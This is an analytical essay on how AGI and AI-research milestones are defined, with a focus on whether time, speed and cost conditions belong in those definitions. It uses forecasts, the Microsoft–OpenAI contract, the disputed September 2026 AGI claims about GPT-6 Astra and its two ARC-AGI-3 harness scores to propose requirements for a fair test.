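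The Superhuman AI Researcher extends this to all of AI research. Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Besides coding, the system needs research taste, meaning good judgment about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run, and what to learn from them. It may use 1% of the company's computation for that judgment and 5% for coding.

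This kind of choice depends on speed, cost and quality together. Suppose a company's 1,000 engineers each work 40 hours a week and take 8 hours to fix a fault, so together they fix 5,000 faults a week. A copy of Machine A runs all 168 hours of the week and fixes 2.1 faults. If 5% of the company's computers can run 2,400 copies, the machines fix 5,040 faults a week, slightly more than the engineers, and the company might choose the machines even though each repair takes more than three days. If that 5% can run only 500 copies, the company keeps its engineers.

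Quality matters as well. If half of Machine A's repairs were wrong, the company would need twice as many copies, and it would have no engineers left to tell the good repairs from the bad. A three-day wait could also be intolerable if a fault shut down the whole business. The company can weigh these factors without a fixed multiple for speed or price.

The result depends on the company. One with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, so it might prefer the AI while a company with fewer chips prefers its staff. Companies are also unlikely to make this choice in practice, because people and AI together usually do better than either alone, so forecasters have to estimate what the company would choose.

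In December 2025, the project's model gave Lifland a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. With each setting at its median, the model gave December 2031 for the superhuman coder. The calculations differ slightly, but they suggest that the superhuman coder's stricter efficiency requirement added about a year.

The one-line definition of TED-AI sets no resource limit, but the model adds one. The system must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs with half of the country's AI computing power. At that rate, doing all of them would take five times the country's AI computing power. A system could therefore qualify as TED-AI years before there was enough computing power to replace the whole remote workforce with it.

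### The forecasts of 2026

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

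Kokotajlo estimates coding uplift at 2 in August and 20 for an Automated Coder, and a simple calculation from these estimates gives a similar answer. The gain over working without AI, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, which at five months each would put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

By November the group expected much faster progress. Everyone who wrote its update now thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so the later medians in the table are out of date.

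The main reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched that effect, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

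Others think the group has moved too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, although he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the further step to TED-AI, to which the group gives a 35–65% chance before 2028. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't show how quickly an automated researcher could master other fields, where data may be hard to collect. This is a good objection to the TED-AI forecast, but it doesn't affect the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

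### Whether cost and speed belong in the definition

The case for including cost and speed is that a machine's effects depend on them. Lifland and Jurkovic wanted to know when AI would start to accelerate AI research. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. A machine that wrote equally good code at a thousand times an engineer's wage would barely speed up progress, because a company could afford so few copies.

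The argument against making cost and speed conditions of the threshold is that a slow and expensive machine with an expert's abilities would still be one of the most important discoveries in the history of science, because it would show that a machine can do such work. Sequencing the human genome was likewise an achievement when an international project announced it in 2003, at a cost of about $3 billion. The price did not fall to $1,000 until more than ten years later.

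Some customers would also pay a very high price. Few companies would pay $800,000 to find the fault, a thousand times the expert's $800 fee. If a leading scientist costs $300,000 a year, a year of equivalent machine work would cost $300 million at the same multiple, but a government might well pay that for a new weapon or a vaccine. Strategic effects could therefore begin long before the machine was cheap enough to replace anyone.

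Prices also change for reasons unrelated to ability, so a price war could move a machine over the threshold and a chip shortage could move it back. The definition of the superhuman coder has another weakness, because the number of agents it requires depends on the number of human engineers. If a company laid off half its engineers, its AI system would need to run only half as many agents to meet the definition.

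These objections are stronger against a definition of AGI than against a milestone for AI research, since such a milestone marks a change in the pace of work. A forecaster who includes cost in a definition of AGI could avoid much of the confusion by also giving a date for when a machine can first do the work at any price.

### How long a thousandfold gap would last

Suppose the first machine to match an expert costs 1,000 times the expert's fee. If the price of the same performance falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a gap of size $G$ closes in

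$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

The machine costs the same as the expert after about five years if its price falls fourfold each year, and after 2.7 years if it falls 13-fold each year. The table shows how the wait changes with the price condition.

| Price condition | Necessary fall in price | At 4 times a year | At 13 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | No wait | No wait |
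| At most five times the expert's fee | 200-fold | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |
| No more than the expert's fee | 1,000-fold | 5.0 years | 2.7 years |
| One-thirtieth of the expert's fee | 30,000-fold | 7.4 years | 4.0 years |

Both rates appear in the paper by Genewein and colleagues. Their conservative fourfold rate for the cost of computation assumes that each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The 13-fold rate is Emberson and Roodman's average for the prices customers pay to reach fixed scores on reasoning, mathematics and science tests. Prices can fall faster than costs because companies compete and find cheaper ways to serve many customers.

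Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A thousandfold price gap would close in two years at the faster rate and in 13 at the slower. Epoch AI found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

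All these rates are for a fixed level of performance, but developers keep trying to improve performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models (the most capable at any time) rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. Each year's best performance costs more than the previous year's best did, even though any given level of performance gets cheaper over time. The first expert-level machine could therefore start with a larger gap than today's models would suggest.

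Genewein and colleagues give further reasons for caution. More advanced systems may need much more computation, and companies may use their new chips for research instead of serving customers. In competitive fields such as cyber-defence, a cheap copy of last year's system may be useless against this year's attackers. METR adds that newer models often reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price, so progress doesn't consist only of the same performance becoming cheaper.

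Researchers disagree about how long high costs last. Toby Ord argues that developers increasingly get better results by letting models think for longer, which adds a cost every time someone uses the model. According to a reply published by Epoch AI, this cost can be large at first but will probably not persist, because the price of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. The formula supports the reply for any fixed task, but Ord's point is stronger for customers who always need the best available model.

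The starting gap may also be much smaller than a thousandfold. Jurkovic guessed that the first systems able to do a superhuman coder's work would cost 10 to 100 times as much per hour as a human engineer. If costs fell fourfold each year, that gap would close in about 1.7 to 3.3 years. But he also thought it plausible that developers would keep their models cheap throughout, in which case there would be no gap.

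### Comparisons that count the cost

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, plots each system's score against its cost per task. This shows whether a high score came from a better system or from more spending. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original puzzles at a cheaper setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost of the more expensive setting at about $3,000 per task, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

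Thus o3 cost about 600 times as much as a person, close to the thousandfold gap in the example. A year later, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, or 2.3 times the human fee. The cost had fallen about 260-fold in one year, far faster than either rate in the table. Estimates of o3's cost vary, however, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for it. The puzzles were also a popular target for developers, and less popular tasks may not get cheaper so quickly.

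One METR measure divides the human cost of reaching a given score by the machine's cost of reaching the same score. For o3, this ratio was 1/600. The ratio still works when the machine is better than people at every budget. METR's other measure, the expenditure horizon, is the largest budget at which the machine does at least as well as a human with the same money, so it has no finite value in that case.

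Matching human and machine budgets is harder when the machine fails on some tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic used a rule from a forecasting survey. The rule ranks tasks by how much it would cost to have people do them. Suppose four tasks would cost $100, $200, $400 and $800, and a machine solves any two. It may spend $300, the human cost of the two cheapest tasks, plus $200 for each of its two failures. If it spends more than $700 in total, its score doesn't count.

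Checking a machine's work can cost much more than running the machine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, at a cost of $361, on GDPval, its test of office and professional tasks. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast and cost 1/474 as much. OpenAI cautioned that such figures cover only the model's running time and usage fees, not human supervision or the work of fitting the result into a real workplace.

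OpenAI therefore also calculated the time and cost with an expert checking every result, a method that METR's review mentions. Checking took 109 minutes on average. GPT-5's work was at least as good as the expert's on about 39% of tasks, and on the other 61% an expert had to do the task again. With 4.5 minutes for the model itself, the average time per task was

$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360\ \text{minutes}$$

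GPT-5's 90-fold advantage in speed shrinks to 1.12-fold when the time experts spend checking and correcting its work is counted, and the saving in cost is similarly small. Newer models need fewer corrections, but if experts still spent 109 minutes checking each result, even a model that was always right would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast. The margin by which GPT-5 met a condition such as "faster and cheaper than an expert" therefore depended almost entirely on whether the checking counted.

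TasteVal, the October 2026 comparison of models and experts, matched them on experimental resources, not money. Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold lead in efficiency therefore doesn't mean the model was cheaper, because the budget left out the experts' pay and the price of the model's tokens. In a study this size, the experts' pay is likely to exceed the cost of computation, since renting one GPU for 40 hours costs roughly $100, about what an expert might charge for an hour. At a leading AI company, where one experiment can occupy thousands of chips for days, a researcher who needs less than half as much computation can save more than a year's salary on a single project.

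## The objection that the threshold has been moved

Suppose a company announces that Machine A has matched the expert, arguing that a fair comparison allows a machine ten times as long. Critics will object that a definition of AGI lowers the threshold if it lets the machine think for longer than the expert, run faster or use multiple copies, and that keeping the old name hides the change. The name matters because people have formed expectations about what it means. A minister who hears that AGI has arrived will plan for what the old definition described.

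### Filling a blank or changing the rule

The company may only have specified a time limit that the old definition left open. If that definition asked for a machine that finds faults as well as an expert, it set no limit, whether 8 hours or ten times that. Most published definitions also leave out a time limit, so a generous one doesn't contradict them. A critic can reply that everybody assumed some limit without stating it. That reply is weak against a limit of ten times the expert's time but strong against a thousand times, which would allow 8,000 hours, or about eleven months, for one fault.

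Replacing a clause is a bigger step. Gubrud's definition requires systems to rival the brain in speed, so anyone who uses it but ignores speed has changed it. Such a change can be made openly, as when the AI Futures Project dropped the superhuman coder's 30-fold requirements. It named the new milestone the Automated Coder, and its model still gave a date for the old one.

The company may also have chosen the limit after seeing the result. If it chose "ten times" because Machine A needed ten times as long, it would have chosen 25 times had the machine needed 200 hours, and any machine that eventually found the fault would have passed. This is the most damaging version of the charge, and it applies even when the old definition did not mention time.

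Critics can also raise the threshold after a machine has met it, for example by saying that the machine should have needed only half the expert's time.

### Marcus's list of redefinitions

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, an essay from early 2025, Gary Marcus accused the AI industry of repeatedly changing the definition of AGI. His own definition, from May 2023, is a flexible, general intelligence at least "comparable" to a human's in resourcefulness and reliability. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, two of the researchers who established the term, approved his definition at the time.

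Marcus described four moves. The first was to define AGI by economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does. He objected that separate special-purpose systems could take over every job, one by one, without any system being general. The second was to define it by profit. The third was to declare too early that AGI had been achieved. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models already were AGI, and Marcus thought they had fitted the definition to whatever the models did. The fourth was to write essays about the consequences of AGI without defining it, and his examples included one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

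Marcus's objection to the charter is a good one, but his chronology is doubtful. He presents the charter's definition as a retreat from an earlier one, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which OpenAI used in February 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates the charter to April 2018, almost five years earlier. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had already proposed judging human-level AI by the jobs it could do. Definitions based on paid work are therefore a long-standing alternative to Marcus's kind of definition, and OpenAI didn't invent them to make the threshold easier to reach.

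Marcus says, correctly, that he has not moved his own threshold, but "comparable" leaves much open, including how long the machine may take. The concrete tests that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed in 2023 are more useful for settling a dispute. They include explaining a film's plot and its characters' motives, cooking competently in any kitchen, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

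Each of his four moves changes the tasks or what counts as success, or leaves both undefined. None concerns time, speed or the number of copies. His essay shows that people redefine AGI when it suits them, but not that they have done so by giving machines longer to think.

### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

The profit definition came from a contract. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. The charter's definition, with its phrase "most economically valuable work", was too vague for a contract.

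A 2023 agreement supplied the missing definition, according to a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which Willison quotes. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This made sense as a contract term because it protected the investors' return before Microsoft lost its rights. But it was useless as an account of intelligence, and Marcus remarked that the iPhone had achieved AGI long ago by this standard.

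However, the profit test did contain a condition on cost. A machine that could do every expert's job would fail the test if running it cost more than customers would pay. A very slow machine might fail too, because few customers would wait for it.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that a threshold in a contract changes the parties' incentives even when the technology stays the same. They think it may reward delay and vagueness. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. According to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AGI as the contract defined it would not come soon, and called any self-declared AGI "benchmark hacking". He may have been right, but his company had a financial interest in that view.

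In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models made after AGI. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, since neither company would decide alone. But the announcement gave the experts no definition to apply, so they would have had to choose one themselves after seeing the system.

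The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, under which OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but no longer an exclusive one. The announcement by Microsoft (2026) doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the new terms the same way. When executives began to announce AGI that September, the payments no longer depended on whether they were right.

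### The charge that critics raise the bar

People who are impressed by current AI often make the opposite complaint. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people change what counts as "real intelligence" whenever a machine achieves it, and then dismiss the ability as mechanical. People treated chess as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 by convincing human judges in conversation that it was a person, the news attracted little attention.

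Raising the threshold is sometimes the right response when a machine passes a test. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that beat the average human score on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. A person's IQ score is informative because people who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on other things. That pattern didn't hold for the program, so its score was poor evidence of general ability, and it was reasonable to ask for a better test. The complaint that the threshold has been moved is fair only against critics who had accepted a test as sufficient and changed their minds once a machine passed it. Some admirers of the Turing test are probably in this position, because Turing offered it as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think.

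Agüera y Arcas accuses critics of a more specific change, telling Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. In his view, generality and level of performance are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general although they could barely write. Many recent definitions do require a high level of performance as well as breadth, but in 1997 Gubrud already wanted machines that "rival or surpass" the brain.

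Both sides may also have agreed less than they thought. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, a rough reference to AGI was enough. Current systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. If machines had improved evenly at everything, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but their abilities are very uneven. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, similarly says that a definition's vagueness shows only when one is close to meeting it. For example, nobody needed to ask whether 80 hours was too long to spend finding the obscure fault until a machine could find it.

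This explanation accounts well for cases where people specify parts of a definition late, including the parts about time. It doesn't justify choosing those parts to get the verdict they want.

### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's official account avoided the term AGI and posted benchmark results (The Next Web, 2026).

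Three days later, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA wrote without any such hedge that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to Fortune (2026). "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. If AGI existed in March, it cannot have arrived in September by the same definition, so either Huang had changed his definition or one of the two announcements was wrong. Because his September post gave no definition, readers cannot tell which.

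Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". A second article in Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang had written that Astra trained on 100,000 of NVIDIA's chips. The incentive is a reason to want the evidence Huang left out, though it doesn't make him wrong.

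People who had seen the same model drew different conclusions from its speed. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Brockman thought Astra's ability to operate a computer was particularly important because it could work through spreadsheets and web pages "often at superhuman speed". Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster. This helped him get more done, but he thought the system still lacked a creative spark. A system that could do everything Goertzel can do would pass a performance threshold set at his level. He evidently has a different kind of definition in mind.

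Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. His argument relies on a definition in which AGI must match every human cognitive ability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses a definition of that kind, so Walsh was not inventing a new threshold for Astra. But failing one such task would not matter under a definition that requires only "most" tasks.

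The AGI Society tried to settle the matter by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years, from the Turing test to Steve Wozniak's, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society found no generally accepted test. Nobody had tried Astra on some of them, and the only evidence for the Turing test came from earlier GPT models. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed one of the listed tests for agents that work at different speeds. They published it in 2010, so researchers had considered the problem of speed long before anybody could gain from a particular solution.

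The society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. A stronger internal model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which Astra then formalized and checked. A company might have several systems that together do everything an expert can do, even though no single system can. The definition also leaves open whether such a collection counts, a question much like whether Machine C's 10,000 copies are one machine.

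Marcus pointed to ten tasks from a bet he made around the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of a system's generality. Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts by switching to these tasks from the Hendrycks definition. The tasks are older than that definition, so he did not make them up in response to Astra, but he chose which standard to apply only after Astra was out. His choice probably made no difference to the verdict, since the Hendrycks definition requires full marks for long-term memory, and Forrester itself says that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run".

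Forrester itself concluded that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had published in August 2025. To its credit, publishing them in advance prevented it from tailoring the definition to the result, but that doesn't make the definition a good one. Forrester's first stage of AGI only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", and researchers used to call a system confined to one domain narrow AI.

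### Two scores on one test

Much of the argument about Astra concerned its two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning. People could cite the higher score to argue that Astra was AGI or the lower score to argue that it wasn't.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. OpenAI had complained about this at the end of July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model had to work out the game afresh at every move and could no longer see its oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material. On the public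 games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort and the total cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning kept | Cost, standard harness | Cost, reasoning kept |
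|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 percentage points with the standard harness, but hardly changed it with the harness that kept the model's reasoning. Longer thinking seems to have partly made up for the lost memory, so the model gained little from thinking harder once it could remember its reasoning. The higher score didn't come from extra time either. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning was kept. The 99.9% score therefore doesn't support the objection that a machine passes the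 threshold by thinking longer than a human.

The 99.9% score is the better one for a comparison with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, all of whom could remember their thinking from one move to the next. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after every move would do much worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the score belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But a performance threshold applies to whatever does the task, and the article acknowledges that any developer can use the same features.

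Astra's score of 62.7% is the one to compare with earlier models. Many reports instead compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admitted that it had made this mistake. On equal terms, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

A harness can also contribute too much to a score. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.16% to 99.95% when it used theirs. If a change of harness can add 70 points to another company's model's score, a score near 100% can't show that Astra in particular was the first AGI. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it run programs, which is a much bigger concession than letting it keep its memory. Astra wrote itself maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize warns that this measures the model together with its tools, which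 the human testers didn't have. Forrester counted the programs as evidence that Astra builds tools, but mentioned them alongside the 62.7%, which came from a different setup.

ARC Prize measures efficiency in moves. With its reasoning kept, Astra at maximum effort took fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, it learned the games at least as efficiently as people do. The measure ignores money and the time spent thinking between moves, so a machine could take a week over each move without losing points. People received about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus a bonus for finishing, so the $18,800 spent to reach the 99.9% score would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. ARC Prize suggests that the electricity equivalent of the energy a brain uses might be a fairer comparison, and puts it at 0.067 cents per game.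 The $12.78 payment is about 19,000 times that amount, so anyone who adds a cost condition to this test has to specify which human cost they mean.

Neither score shows that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result, so it did not move the threshold when it declined to call Astra AGI. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether an AI can improve itself. Few people could pass a test of that second ability, so if ARC Prize made it a condition of AGI, Hofstadter's complaint would be partly justified.

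### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to what OpenAI's charter describes. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Anthropic's table gave about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang had in mind, which means that Astra equalled or beat the professional on about one project in five. OpenAI's charter requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and equalling the professional doesn't meet that standard. Freelance projects are only a small part of the economy, and Astra may do better elsewhere. But on the measure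 that most resembles OpenAI's definition, the claim made in September was premature.

It may not stay premature for long, because the best score, now 41.3%, has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. Anyone who wants an honest answer should decide what "most" means in the charter, and how long an agent may take, before the score rises further.

### Judging the claims, or dropping the word

Aguilera Briones proposes evaluating definitions of AGI before judging whether machines meet them. The method is to score each definition on five criteria and then ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones argues that a company that profits from a definition may still be right, but its definition is suspect as a public standard, like a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Aguilera Briones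 also doubts that better evidence about machines will end the dispute, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise and people disagree about what deserves it.

The questions about interest work well on the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Both companies wrote the profit test and had money at stake, and outsiders learned of the test from leaked documents. The questions help less with a bad definition that nobody profits from. The proposal is also untested, since Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and another judge might score them differently.

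Toner would rather stop using the term AGI. She thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was plainly general in some sense but not at human level in most ways. She suggests naming the particular change one expects, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

People who use these milestones are more likely to mean the same thing than people who use "AGI". A new name also removes the old expectations, but its users still need to specify time and cost. Even a milestone as narrow as the superhuman coder needed conditions on speed, numbers and computing power. The term "AGI" is also unlikely to disappear while OpenAI's charter contains it, even though Altman now calls it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

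### A fair test

If people keep using the term AGI, the disputes above suggest four requirements for a test of it. Whoever sets the test should fix its terms before seeing the result, because otherwise they could adjust the terms to make any machine pass or fail. They should state the resources available to the machine and the humans, including time, money, memory and tools, since the two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from conditions that differed only in what the machine could remember. They should have nothing to gain from the result. Finally, the test should still serve the purpose people wanted the term for. The table applies the first three requirements.

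| Claim or test | Date of the terms | Resources | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit test in the contract | 2023 | Costs count, because they reduce profit; no human comparison | Both companies had money at stake |
| Forrester's first stage of AGI | August 2025 | No human comparison | Sells advice about technology |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Before Astra | Moves compared; costs published for both sides | ARC Prize has no model to sell |
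| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | Proposed in July 2026, after Sol's low score but before Astra's | The same, with memory closer to a person's | OpenAI proposed it and benefited |
| Huang's statement in September | None | None | Sells the chips |

The profit test had the earliest date in the table and would have been fairly easy to apply, but it fails the requirement about purpose, because people who feared or hoped for AGI weren't thinking about a company's profits. That requirement is the hardest to apply, since people have wanted the term for different purposes. Goertzel and others used it to distinguish general systems from narrow ones. An 80-hour wait is irrelevant to that distinction, but it matters to an employer who wants to know when machines could do an expert's job.

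It is also hard to find experts on AI who have no stake in it, but opponents can write the terms together. Marcus and Brundage did this for their ten-to-one bet. Marcus is a well-known sceptic and Brundage is optimistic about AI progress, so neither could bias the tasks in his own favour without the other noticing.

A company that hadn't thought about time until Machine A finished its first fault could still meet the requirement about dates by publishing the tenfold limit, with its reasons, and applying it to the next fault. OpenAI's complaint about the standard harness was similar. OpenAI made it after Sol's poor score, so it was a weak defence of Sol, but the argument for keeping a model's reasoning had been public for five weeks when Astra played the games.
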